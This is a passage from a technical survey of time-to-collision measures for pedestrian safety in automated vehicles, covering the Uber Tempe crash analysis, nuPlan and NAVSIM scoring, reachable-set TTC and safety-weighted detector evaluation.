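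Discarding the track explains only part of the failure. From 2.6 to 1.5 s before impact the class stayed "bicycle", so the software again had a track, and the pedestrian walked almost 2 m sideways. The software still predicted that she would travel along the left through lane. The goal assigned to a bicycle in a traffic lane apparently outweighed her measured movement, but this is an inference, since the NTSB notes that the prediction used more factors than its table lists.

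At 1.5 s before impact, the software reclassified the pedestrian as "other" and planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking toward that side at 1.7 m/s and would be 2.5 m further over by the time the SUV arrived. The manoeuvre was no longer possible 0.3 s later.

When the software finally detected the danger, 1.2 s before impact, its prediction was still wrong. It classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the SUV's lane in the same direction. It found a conflict because a slow bicycle directly ahead is in the way whether or not it is crossing. Her classification had only just changed, as it had at 2.6 s, but this time the software assigned her a goal immediately. The record does not include a reason for the difference.

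The role of the crosswalk is less clear. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, so its rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks never applied directly. The NTSB attributes the missing classification to the lack of a crosswalk and writes that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the more precise analysis in its final report, the software could identify pedestrians anywhere but gave them no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. On that account, if the software had assigned such a goal, classifying her as a pedestrian even briefly could have led it to predict a collision course without any track, as the bicycle goal did at 1.2 s.

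### What constant velocity would have predicted

A two-dimensional TTC that used no classes or goals would have done better. The calculations in this part and the next use the NTSB's figures but are not the NTSB's own. As in the earlier walking example, the pedestrian is a disc with a radius of 0.3 m and the car is 2 m wide. Here the car is in the middle of its lane. The last column gives the range of walking speeds at which the front of the car would hit her.

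| Time before impact | SUV's distance | TTC at constant velocity | Speeds that lead to a frontal hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 107 m | 5.4 s | 1.5 to 1.9 m/s |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | 3.7 s | 1.3 to 2.0 m/s |
| 2.1 s | 40 m | 2.0 s | 1.0 to 2.3 m/s |

The TTC is slightly shorter than the true time because the SUV was slowing down for a planned right turn.

At 5.6 s before impact, an error of 0.3 m/s in the pedestrian's walking speed would have been enough for a forecast to miss the collision. By 2.1 s, the forecast could tolerate an error of 0.6 m/s. If the software had started a new track at 2.6 s, when the class became "bicycle", it would have had half a second of positions by 2.1 s. With position errors of 10 cm, the speed computed from them would have been off by at most 0.4 m/s. So even with the track repeatedly discarded, extrapolating from that half-second would have predicted the collision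 at 2.1 s, almost exactly when the SUV had to start braking.

### Braking limits and the one-second suppression

Uber limited the software to a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² and a maximum jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of 5 m/s³. At that jerk, deceleration takes 1.4 s to rise from zero to 7 m/s².

From 45 mph (20.1 m/s), the SUV covers 25.9 m during this build-up and slows to 15.2 m/s. It then needs another 16.5 m to stop at 7 m/s². Without braking, it would cover the total of 42.4 m in 2.1 s, so the software had to start braking about 2.1 s before impact to stop short of the pedestrian within its limits. (The SUV was already slowing slightly, so the exact moment on the NTSB's timeline is nearer 2.2 s.) The software detected the emergency 1.2 s before impact, almost a second too late.

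Uber's limits, not the tyres or the road, accounted for nearly half of that lead time. Police tests showed that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², at the crash site. The first two rows of the table use the formula for the latest braking point, v/(2a), and the other two also include the build-up of braking.

| Braking from 45 mph | Latest braking point | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² at once | 1.1 s | 22 m |
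| 7 m/s² at once | 1.4 s | 29 m |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ (after the crash) | 1.6 s | 32 m |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ (at the time of the crash) | 2.1 s | 42 m |

The jerk limit alone moved the latest braking point 0.7 s earlier. A low limit gives passengers a smoother ride, but the software must then predict a pedestrian's path correctly much further ahead.

The SUV did not have to stop to avoid the collision, because the pedestrian was also moving. If she had kept walking, braking 1.9 s before impact would have slowed the SUV just enough for her to clear its path. The length of the bicycle reduces this small margin.

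The NTSB also arrives at 2.1 s, but as the time the SUV would take to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g. It concludes that an attentive driver could have stopped short of the pedestrian by braking within 3.5 s of the first detection, that is, no later than 2.1 s before impact. This limit is stricter than necessary, since braking at 0.92 g could have started as late as about 1.1 s before impact.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding the collision would take more braking or jerk than the limits allowed. When the software detected one, it held back its planned braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it introduced this "action suppression" because false alarms would otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the second, the software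 braked up to its limits if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Together, these rules prevented hard braking in nearly every real emergency. If braking within the limits could not avoid a collision at the start of the one-second suppression, it could not do so at the end, with 20 m less road. The software would brake hard only if the situation had eased during the suppression, for instance because the pedestrian had stopped. In Tempe, the SUV had about 22 m left when the suppression began and travelled 19 m before the alert sounded. The operator received no signal at the start of the suppression, when it could still have been useful.

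Without the suppression, if the software had begun braking within its limits at 1.2 s, the SUV would still have hit her, but at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39 mph. Given those limits, the late estimate did more harm than the suppression. Unrestricted braking at 9 m/s² after a build-up of 0.4 s, however, would have cut the impact speed to about 14 mph.

Some accounts of the crash give slightly different figures. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, stated that the system recognized the emergency 1.3 s before impact and that the limit for emergency braking was 6.5 m/s². The later reports changed these figures to 1.2 s and 7 m/s².

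### Volvo's own emergency brake

The XC90 came from the factory with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, a system that might have saved the pedestrian in Tempe. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module had no way to prioritize one braking command over another.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done. It used the SUV's recorded speed and position, and 20 combinations of walking speed and crossing angle for the pedestrian, guided by the video from the vehicle. In each variant she walked in a straight line at constant speed. The system warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and braked 1.4 s before impact, and the SUV avoided her in 17 of the 20 variants. Sometimes it did so without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three variants it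 hit her at less than 10 mph.

This result favours the constant-velocity assumption, but Volvo built that assumption into the pedestrian's movement and also assumed ideal sensors, although the crash happened at night. According to the NTSB, the system could respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the SUV was travelling at nearly 44 mph when the simulated braking began. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support by reproducing the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

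### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 s until 1 s before impact. The NTSB also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's lax oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross at that spot while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. A few months before the collision, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* found that its automated-driving division had no separate operational safety department. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) recounts that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled with the victim's family.

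### Uber's changes and the re-run

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. By then it had changed the rules that had failed in Tempe. When an object's class changes, the software now keeps all of its earlier positions and uses them together with the goals for the new class, which for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk can include crossing the road. Uber also removed the suppression period in steps, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash it can't prevent, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's emergency brake now stays on, because Uber moved its own radars to another frequency.

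Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but this is weak evidence that the same would hold on faster roads. With the new jerk limit and a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², a vehicle can wait until about 1.0 s before impact to brake at 25 mph, compared with 1.6 s at 45 mph, so at the lower speed the software doesn't have to predict a pedestrian's path as far ahead.

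The NTSB asked Uber to assess its software changes, so Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact, at a distance of 88 m. It predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path and started controlled braking more than 4 s before impact. Stopping from 45 mph in the remaining distance takes a steady deceleration of only about 2.5 m/s², so the vehicle would have avoided her without emergency braking.

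The re-run shows that the sensor data were good enough to predict the collision early. It is weaker evidence of how the new software would perform elsewhere, because Uber carried out the test itself, on a single scene that its developers had good reason to study closely. The new version also contained other improvements, so it is unclear how much the preserved track contributed. Once the software had classified the pedestrian correctly, the re-run no longer tested the hardest case, in which a pedestrian's class keeps changing.

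### Class changes in other systems

Automated vehicles from companies other than Uber also reclassify road users. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, examined 1,118 hours of driving data from Lyft's automated vehicles and found that 2.1% of all tracked road users were reclassified at least once. Most of these switched between "unknown" and a known class, but about 14,500 switched from one known class to another. One was a pedestrian right next to the vehicle who was reclassified as a car while waiting to cross.

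Ivanovic and colleagues tried smoothing the classes over time by taking the most frequent class in a half-second window, but this removed only 1 to 3% of the switches because the wrong classes usually lasted longer than that. Smoothing would not have helped much in Tempe either, where "other" lasted a full second after the lidar first detected the woman. Ivanovic and colleagues instead passed the probabilities of all the classes to the forecasting model and used the same simple motion model for every road user, with no class-specific limits. This improved forecasts when the class was uncertain. The approach is limited, however, because in the Lyft data the probabilities were close to 100% for a single class even on objects that later switched.

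Developers can also test for the fault before it causes a crash. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the Tempe crash and proposes a requirement that a computer can check on recorded drives without human labels. Within one second of detecting an object, the software must assign it a class that then stays the same until the object disappears. In Tempe, the software had broken this requirement by 4.2 s before impact, two seconds before the SUV had to brake. Uber's fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, so the company probably had recordings of the same fault.

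The software could have met the requirement of Hekmatnejad and colleagues with a steady but wrong class. If it had classified the woman as a bicycle throughout, it could still have predicted that she would follow the left through lane. Comparing each predicted position with the position measured a second later would reveal this error, also without labels. For the prediction made 2.5 s before impact, the two positions would have differed sideways by about 1.7 m.

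## Time-to-collision along the vehicle's planned path

TTC depends on the pedestrian's path, which the software predicted wrongly in Tempe, and on the ego vehicle's path. Hayward's division and the two-dimensional form both assume that the vehicle keeps its present speed and heading. An automated vehicle can instead use its planned path, a list of positions and speeds that its software has already chosen for the next few seconds. TTC along the planned path is the earliest time at which the vehicle, following its plan, would touch the pedestrian. The calculation still assumes that the pedestrian moves at constant velocity, since the pedestrian's plans are unknown.

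### A right turn across a crosswalk

Suppose a car 2 m wide is about to turn right into a side street at a steady 5 m/s (18 km/h). Its front will follow a quarter circle with a radius of 8 m and then go straight for 4 m to the crosswalk. A woman has just stepped off the far kerb of the side street. She is 12.6 m ahead of the car and 12 m to its right, and she walks at 1.4 m/s toward the lane the car will enter.

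If the car kept its heading, it would never come near the pedestrian, so her straight-line TTC is infinite. Along the planned path, her TTC is 3.3 s. In that time she walks 4.6 m, and the front of the car travels 16.6 m and reaches her in the middle of the lane. The straight-line TTC stays infinite until the car has turned through about 75 degrees, 1.2 s before impact. The car can still stop from 5 m/s in that time, but the software has only about 0.7 s to confirm the detection before the car must brake hard.

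Using the planned path also removes false alarms. A pedestrian crossing the main road 20 m straight ahead has a straight-line TTC of 4 s, even though the car will turn off before it reaches them.

TTC along the planned path depends on the planned speeds as well as the path's shape. If the software has detected the woman and plans to stop for her, her TTC along that plan is infinite. To learn which pedestrians the sensors must not miss, a developer therefore has to compute TTC for the plan the car would have followed if she had not been there.

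### The TTC scores in nuPlan and NAVSIM

Two public benchmarks use TTC to grade planning software on recorded traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, nuPlan, which contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In its closed-loop test, the planning software drives a simulated car through a recorded scene and may depart from what the human driver did.

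*Driving is a Game* (2025) describes nuPlan's TTC rule. The scorer computes the time until the ego vehicle and another object collide if both keep their current speed and heading. It considers objects ahead, vehicles in cross traffic and, when the ego vehicle changes lanes or drives through an intersection, objects to the side. The plan scores 1 if TTC stays above 0.95 s and 0 otherwise. *ASSCG* (2026) gives the same 0.95 s threshold.

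*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the other benchmark, in which the software receives real camera and lidar data once and outputs a single 4 s trajectory. A simulated car then follows the trajectory, and the simulator updates its position ten times a second. At each step, the scorer projects the car forward at constant velocity and heading. If TTC falls below the threshold at any step, the TTC score is 0. The paper's main text doesn't state the threshold, but the score is a reimplementation of nuPlan's.

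Both benchmarks take a weighted average of the TTC, progress and comfort scores, then multiply it by penalties such as one for at-fault collisions. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formulas for both versions of NAVSIM.

| Benchmark | Weight of TTC | Highest score for a plan that breaks the TTC bound |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, closed loop | 5 of 16 | 0.69 |
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 5 of 12 | 0.58 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 5 of 16 | 0.69 |

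Both rules use the plan to place the car at each step, but then compute TTC straight ahead from that position, not along the plan as the crosswalk example does. With a bound of 0.95 s this makes little difference, because the car in the example has nearly finished its turn by the time TTC is that low. Plans that hit someone usually score zero anyway, and the bound is so low that the TTC score otherwise matters only for plans that narrowly avoid a collision, such as one that brakes very late.

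The bound is also the same at every speed, but the latest braking point comes earlier as speed rises. With the brake build-up assumed above, that point is a TTC of 0.95 s at just under 50 km/h and 1.13 s at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, a plan can therefore let a pedestrian's TTC fall to 1.0 s and still get the full score, although the car could no longer stop before reaching her.

A larger gap is that a plan can take the car close past a pedestrian and still get a full score, because the TTC is infinite. *NuPlan* (2021), the first published version of the benchmark, proposed a separate measure of the car's relative speed as it passes pedestrians and cyclists. The list of scores that Karnchanachari and colleagues published three years later does not include this measure.

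The choice of test scenes removes more of the dangerous encounters. To keep only scenes with an acceptable solution and clean annotations, the NAVSIM team discarded every scene in which the human driver's own trajectory scored below 0.8. A trajectory that breaks the TTC bound scores at most 0.58, so the filter removed every scene in which the human driver broke it, and human drivers therefore score exactly 100% on TTC in the NAVSIM test set. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a similar exemption in version 2, where a plan loses no points for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in that scene.

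### Pedestrians who do not react

Pedestrians in nuPlan repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the simulated car does. Even in the "reactive" traffic mode, only vehicles respond, by adjusting their distance to whatever is ahead. Karnchanachari and colleagues explain that pedestrians and cyclists are often uncooperative and therefore hard to model. In version 1 of NAVSIM, all road users replay the recording.

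This distorts the TTC score in both directions. Suppose a woman waited at the kerb because the recorded driver did not slow down. If the software under test slows down to let her cross, she stays at the kerb, and the plan loses progress points for no gain. A real pedestrian might have stepped out, and the benchmark never tests how the software would have responded. Conversely, a woman who crossed behind the recorded car may walk into the path of a simulated car that drives more slowly. A real pedestrian would have seen the car and waited.

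The pedestrian data are also less accurate than the vehicle data. Karnchanachari and colleagues used a neural network to correct the positions and velocities of vehicles after tracking, but not those of pedestrians. They report that a small number of pedestrians move at unrealistically high speeds, possibly because of annotation errors. A wrong velocity can create or hide a TTC violation. They also left out night drives and heavy rain.

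Recent papers have criticised the use of a fixed future. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the NAVSIM score does not measure long-horizon driving among road users who react to the ego vehicle. *nuPlan-R* (2025) rebuilds nuPlan with reactive agents and adds a pass rate, the share of scenarios in which every core score exceeds 0.5, so that good comfort or progress cannot offset poor safety.

The NAVSIM team compared their score with results from nuPlan's closed-loop simulator and found that switching the simulator to reactive traffic hardly changed the correlation. This is reassuring only for vehicles, because nuPlan's pedestrians do not react in either mode.

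Software trained on the rule can have the same gaps. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM challenge trained a network to predict the benchmark's partial scores for many candidate trajectories and used the predictions to choose one. A network trained this way learns to avoid a TTC below the bound, but the TTC score does not reward leaving a pedestrian more room than the bound requires.

### The Behavioral Safety Assessment

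An outside tester usually has no access to the planned path and has to judge the path the car actually drove. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, did this for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In simulation, the car approached at 5 m/s while a pedestrian either crossed at a crosswalk or walked along the roadside and suddenly began to cross where there was no crosswalk.

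Liu and colleagues varied the pedestrian's speed and the car's distance when she began to cross. They graded each case by the braking needed to avoid her, from low risk (0.33 to 1.96 m/s²) to high risk (3.78 to 7.06 m/s²), and left out cases where braking could not prevent a collision. They ran every case three times. The system fails the situation if it collides in any run.

Runs without a collision fall into one of five categories, from aggressive to ultra-conservative, based on their worst result across four measures. The table omits the two intermediate categories, assertive and conservative.

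| Measure | Aggressive | Normal | Ultra-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | below 1.0 s | 1.5 to 2.0 s | 5.0 s or more |
| Clearance ahead: smallest distance from the car to the shared area while she is in it | below 0.5 m | 3 to 8 m | above 15 m |
| Lateral distance: from her to the car's path while the car is in the shared area | below 0.9 m | 1.5 to 2.0 m | above 3.0 m |
| Normalised minimum TTC | 1.5 or more | 0 to 1 | below −0.5 |

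The normalised TTC compares the lowest TTC in the run with two reference values. A result of 0 means the lowest TTC was the same as if the car had braked at once, and 1 means it was the same as if the car had braked after 1.5 s, a typical human delay. Liu and colleagues also record the reaction time, the time until the car starts to brake, and call it fast below 0.7 s and slow from 1.5 s. The reaction time helps explain a result but does not affect the category. They took the PET boundaries from earlier studies but chose most of the boundaries for clearance ahead themselves.

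Without a crosswalk, the car hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs, including 21 of the 27 low-risk runs. In some of these collisions, the car was more than 20 m away, or over four seconds of driving, when she began to cross. Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact state of every road user, so poor detection did not cause the collisions. Reported reaction times ranged from 1.0 to 3.1 s, and the car was still travelling at 5 m/s whenever it began to brake.

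In 15 of the 21 runs without a collision, the car reached the crossing point before the pedestrian. In the other six, which all began with the car about 25 m away, it stopped for her.

At the crosswalk, the same software had no collisions in 150 runs. It braked every time, after 0.6 to 1.5 s, and always kept at least 4.5 m from the shared area while she was in it. But it was too cautious in 99 runs, where it either waited at least 5 s after she had left or had still not moved on when the test ended. Liu and colleagues tested the software as a black box, so the measures show that it brakes late away from crosswalks but not why.

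PET and normalised TTC gave conflicting ratings for the collision-free runs without a crosswalk. When the car passed just ahead of the pedestrian, PET was between −0.6 and 0 s (negative because the car went first), which counts as aggressive, but normalised TTC was 0.81 to 1.22, on the border between normal and assertive. When the car stopped with more than 6 m to spare, normalised TTC was 1.59 to 3.69, which counts as aggressive, because the car had braked much later than it could have. Normalised TTC alone would have ranked the near misses as safer than the runs in which the car gave way.

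Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 on a track, using a child dummy that crossed where there was no crosswalk. The car avoided the dummy in all five cases. Five cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Liu and colleagues present them only as a demonstration of the method.

### A radar filter that follows the plan

The planned path can also determine how a vehicle filters its sensor data. Radar produces many false points, and developers remove most of them by discarding weak reflections. Pedestrians reflect radar weakly, so this filter also removes points that come from real people. *SAFERad* (Brühl, Glönkler and colleagues, 2025) switches the filter off in places critical to the planned path. The method is meant for automated parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h.

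The plan consists of 15 positions and speeds covering the next 3 s. Around it, Brühl and colleagues draw a "drive tube" as wide as the car plus 0.1 m on each side. Each radar point receives a score from 0 to 1, the product of three factors:

- the square of the speed the car would have at that point, relative to the square of 30 km/h
- the point's position, which counts fully inside the tube and falls to zero over the next 2 m
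- the point's distance along the path, compared with the distance the car needs to react and stop

A point that scores at least 0.1 counts as critical. For the next five radar cycles, the software keeps all reflections around it, however weak, within a circle that grows from 0.2 to 1.0 m. The score uses the same plan as a TTC but isn't one, because it doesn't include the pedestrian's velocity.

Testing the method required pedestrians in danger. Brühl and colleagues used RadarScenes, a dataset of about four and a half hours of driving in which people have labelled the radar points by type of object, and found that nobody in it was about to be hit. They therefore left the pedestrians where they were and bent the car's path toward them. The new path is a circular arc from the car to a pedestrian or cyclist. For a person x metres ahead and y metres to the side, its radius is:

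r = (x² + y²)/(2y)

To reach a pedestrian 10 m ahead and 3 m to the side, for example, the car would have to follow an arc with a radius of 18 m. At 8.5 m/s, the highest speed allowed, its lateral acceleration would be 4.0 m/s². Brühl and colleagues accepted arcs with a radius of at least 6 m and a lateral acceleration of at most 8 m/s². They found a reachable person in 109 of the 158 recordings, which gave them 187,106 truly critical radar points.

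With the threshold at 0.1, the paper reports a recall of 95.02% and a precision of 3.69%. Precision is low because the score cannot distinguish a person from a wall or a lamp post. However, the paper also lists 36,243 missed critical points, which would make recall about 81%, and the reported precision is consistent with this lower recall. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The effect on the filter is clearer. An ordinary filter that discards reflections below −10 dBm² (a measure of how strongly an object reflects) left only 7.0% of the critical points in clusters, the groups of nearby points that are the first step toward recognising an object. The new method raised this share to 76.6%, and it stayed between 76% and 78% for all four filter strengths that Brühl and colleagues tried. However, the total number of clustered points also rose from 1.7 to 5.3 million, and an unknown share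 of them is noise.

These results apply only to pedestrians already on the planned path, because Brühl and colleagues defined the critical pedestrians by drawing the path through them. A pedestrian who is about to walk into the drive tube from 4 m away does not count as critical unless one of the drawn arcs happens to lead to them. The car also never drove these arcs, so the experiment could test single moments but not whether the car would have braked in time.

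### The pedestrian beside the path

In all of these uses, a pedestrian beside the path counts as safe until she moves or the plan changes. Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h and a woman is standing 15 m ahead, 2.5 m to the side of its planned centre line. Her TTC is infinite. If the software now plans to move 1.5 m toward her to get around a parked van, her TTC drops at once to 1.8 s, although neither she nor the car has yet changed speed or direction. In Tempe, Uber's software made a change of this kind when it planned to steer right around the pedestrian.

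A planner can guard against this by computing TTC for each candidate path before choosing one. The rule-based planner from which NAVSIM takes its score grades its candidate paths this way, and it would compute a TTC of 1.8 s for the path around the van. But checking more paths for the car would not have predicted the change in the pedestrian's path in the runs without a crosswalk.

The check also fails if the software has not detected the woman. The method of Brühl and colleagues still applies the full filter beside the drive tube, so if the car relies on radar alone, the filter may have removed her weak reflections by the time the planner compares candidate paths. The space next to the van then looks empty to the planner. Once the new path runs through her position, the method treats her reflections as critical, however weak, and switches off the filter around them. The software still needs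 another three to five radar cycles to form a track. At about 50 ms per cycle, the car travels 1.3 to 2.1 m in that time.

Brühl and colleagues also tried treating every moving radar point as critical, regardless of the plan. This put 82.0% of the critical points into clusters, more than the drive tube did, and picked up people walking outside the tube. But it also flagged more than twice as many non-critical points as the drive tube did, and it would not flag the woman in this example because she is standing still.

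## Time-to-collision between reachable sets

Reachable sets cover every movement a pedestrian could make instead of assuming constant velocity, so even someone standing beside the road can have a finite TTC. Researchers at Bosch and the Technical University of Munich compute TTC between such sets to identify the pedestrians a detector must not miss, and to train detectors to miss fewer of them. The detectors are neural networks that draw boxes around people in camera images.

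### Building the two sets

In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) start from the pedestrian's present position, velocity and acceleration. A motion model gives the range of changes she could make at each moment. Her reachable set at time τ follows from that range and includes positions she would reach only by an unlikely route. The limits of that range come from the group's earlier framework, and the paper does not list them.

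The ego vehicle's set is much narrower because the car is assumed to keep its present speed and stay in its lane. A map supplies the centre line of the current lane and of the lanes that follow it along the planned route, so the set follows bends in the road.

With R for each set, the reachable-set TTC is:

TTC = smallest τ for which R_ego(τ) and R_ped(τ) have a point in common

The two sets are compared at the same instant, so a spot that the car leaves before the pedestrian could reach it does not count. Lyssenko and colleagues credit this version of TTC to *Towards threat metric evaluation in complex urban scenarios* (Schneider, Butz and colleagues, 2021).

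In the earlier crossing example, the car drives at 10 m/s and the woman is 30 m ahead and 4 m to the side of its centre line. Suppose that she now stands still but may move in any direction at up to 2.8 m/s. After t seconds her centre is somewhere in a disc with a radius of 2.8t. The nearest front corner of the car is 30 − 10t metres from her along the road and 3 m across it. With her body radius of 0.3 m, the sets meet when

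√((30 − 10t)² + 3²) = 2.8t + 0.3

which gives t = 2.4 s. The movement behind this figure is a fast walk diagonally toward the oncoming car, about 6 m along the road and 3 m across it. If she could only walk straight across, the sets would first meet when the bumper arrives, at 3.0 s.

A limit on acceleration, unlike a limit on speed alone, takes the pedestrian's current velocity into account, because she needs time to change it. The last column of the table uses 1 m/s², a value chosen for illustration.

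| Pedestrian now | TTC at constant velocity | Any direction, up to 2.8 m/s | Any change of velocity, up to 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| stands still | infinite | 2.4 s | 2.7 s |
| walks toward the lane at 1.5 m/s | 3.0 s | 2.4 s | 2.6 s |
| walks toward the lane at 2.0 m/s | infinite | 2.4 s | 2.6 s |
| walks away from the lane at 1.5 m/s | infinite | 2.4 s | none before the car has passed |

Both kinds of set remove the jump from 3.0 s to infinity between the second and third rows. They are also less sensitive to the measurement errors that make a constant-velocity forecast unreliable. If the software misplaces the standing woman by half a metre, her TTC of 2.4 s changes by about 0.04 s at most. An error of 0.4 m/s in her velocity, which was enough to make the forecast miss a real collision in the earlier example, has no effect under the speed limit and shifts the TTC by less than 0.1 s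 under the acceleration limit. The drawback is that a bystander gets about the same TTC as someone on a collision course.

### Missed pedestrians in Argoverse

Developers usually grade a detector by counting all misses equally. The Munich and Bosch group first departed from this in *From Evaluation to Verification* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2021), which used distance alone to decide which pedestrians matter. *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2022) replaced distance with TTC between reachable sets and applied it to Argoverse 1.1, a public dataset of recorded drives with maps. The group compared each pedestrian's TTC with what RetinaNet, a widely used detector, had found in the camera image.

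The detector missed people in potentially dangerous encounters, and the misses remained after software linked its detections into tracks. Two neural networks with similar scores on the usual measures also differed considerably in the number of critical scenarios the method found, so a developer could not have identified the safer one from those scores alone.

The 2022 method yielded only 32 pedestrian tracks. A later paper from the same group, *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024), raised this to 142 by correcting labels that had given a pedestrian a new identity each time she reappeared from behind an obstacle. The paper highlights 17 of the 142 as including critical cases in which the detector missed the pedestrian or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than half of the area the two boxes covered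 together. The limit for a critical TTC was 2 s.

In one of these tracks, the detector first found the pedestrian at a TTC of 2.5 s and lost her at about 2.25 s. For such cases, the 2024 paper proposes a check that needs no labels while driving. The software uses earlier detections to estimate where the pedestrian's box should now be, then measures how the pixels inside it move from one image to the next. A sudden change in that motion suggests that the detector has lost a person who is still there. At the more sensitive of two settings, the check caught every miss with a TTC of up to 1 s and 94% of those between 1 and 2 s, while wrongly flagging at most 2% of correct detections. These figures were obtained using the annotated boxes of the missed people. With estimated boxes, the check gave the same result for about 97% of the misses, but it needs at least two earlier detections, so it cannot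 help a pedestrian whom the detector has never found.

### Earlier weights for detection errors

A threshold sorts pedestrians into critical and uncritical. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, had instead given every object a weight between 0 and 1. The weight combines three quantities: the present distance between the object and the ego vehicle, the closest distance they will reach at constant velocity, and the time until then. Each quantity x becomes a score through a downward parabola with a cut-off Z, beyond which the score is zero:

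score = 1 − (x/Z)²

The parabola falls slowly near the car and faster toward the cut-off. The three scores combine as κ = 1 − (1 − κd)(1 − κr)(1 − κt), where κd is the score for distance, κr for the closest distance and κt for time. The total is therefore 1 if any one score is 1.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi use the weights to redefine recall and precision. Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of all real objects, so missing a car on a collision course lowers recall more than missing one that is driving away. They compute the weights in the numerator from the position and velocity that the detector estimated, which penalises a detector that finds an object but underestimates the danger. Their weighted precision penalises false detections most when they are close to the automated car or on a collision course with it, because the car may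 brake unnecessarily.

The weight depends strongly on the cut-offs. With 25 m, 5 m and 2 s, one of the settings that Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried, the woman who walks into the car's path at 1.5 m/s gets a weight of 0.97, the one who just gets across at 2 m/s gets 0.77, and the one who stands 4 m to the side gets 0.36, so the measure grades near misses. With 50 m, 10 m and 8 s, also within the range they tried, even the bystander gets 0.99, and the measure no longer separates the three cases.

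Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, under 1,500 combinations of cut-offs. When a detection had to lie within 4 m of the object's true centre, the weighted ranking differed from the usual one in 1,425 combinations. With a limit of 0.5 m, it differed in 567. But many of these changes reordered detectors that were nearly tied. In one case, a detector lost first place by 0.7895 to 0.7903. The experiment covered only cars, not pedestrians.

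### The low-speed blind spot and the combined score

Lyssenko and colleagues reused the parabola for TTC between reachable sets. They needed a second quantity because the 2022 method assumes that a slow car will stay slow. The car's reachable set then covers little ground, so a pedestrian right next to it can have a long TTC.

Suppose a car is waiting at a red light and a woman is standing 5 m ahead of its bumper. If she can accelerate at no more than 1 m/s², her reachable set reaches the stationary car after 3.2 s, so she is not critical under a limit of 2 s. But if the light turns green and the car pulls away at 2 m/s², it reaches her in 2.2 s even if she never moves. An evaluation based on TTC alone would not penalize a detector for missing her, although she is one of the most important people to detect.

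The 2024 score for each pedestrian therefore adds distance:

κ = (2κc + κd)/3

Here κc is the parabola applied to the reachable-set TTC, and κd is the parabola applied to the distance from the car. Lyssenko and colleagues give the TTC double weight because it accounts for how both the car and the pedestrian move.

They do not give the cut-offs. With invented cut-offs of 4 s and 40 m, the woman at the red light has κc = 0.41 and κd = 0.98, so κ = 0.60. The standing woman in the crossing example, with a TTC of 2.4 s and a distance of 30 m, has κc = 0.64 and κd = 0.43, so κ = 0.57. The two weights are nearly equal, and the distance term contributes more than half of the weight for the woman at the red light.

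The weighted average covers the blind spot only in part. Distance can contribute at most a third, so someone touching a parked car gets no more than 0.33 if her TTC is beyond the cut-off. In the formula by Ceccarelli and Montecchi, she would get 1. (A measure by Gamerdinger and colleagues handles the standing vehicle differently, with a zone of at least 6 m around it.)

### Training a detector with the score

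During training, a detector outputs a probability p that a given box contains a pedestrian, and a loss function turns each error into a penalty. The training procedure adjusts the network to lower the total penalty. RetinaNet and FCOS, the two detectors in the study, use the focal loss:

FL = −α(1 − p)^γ log p

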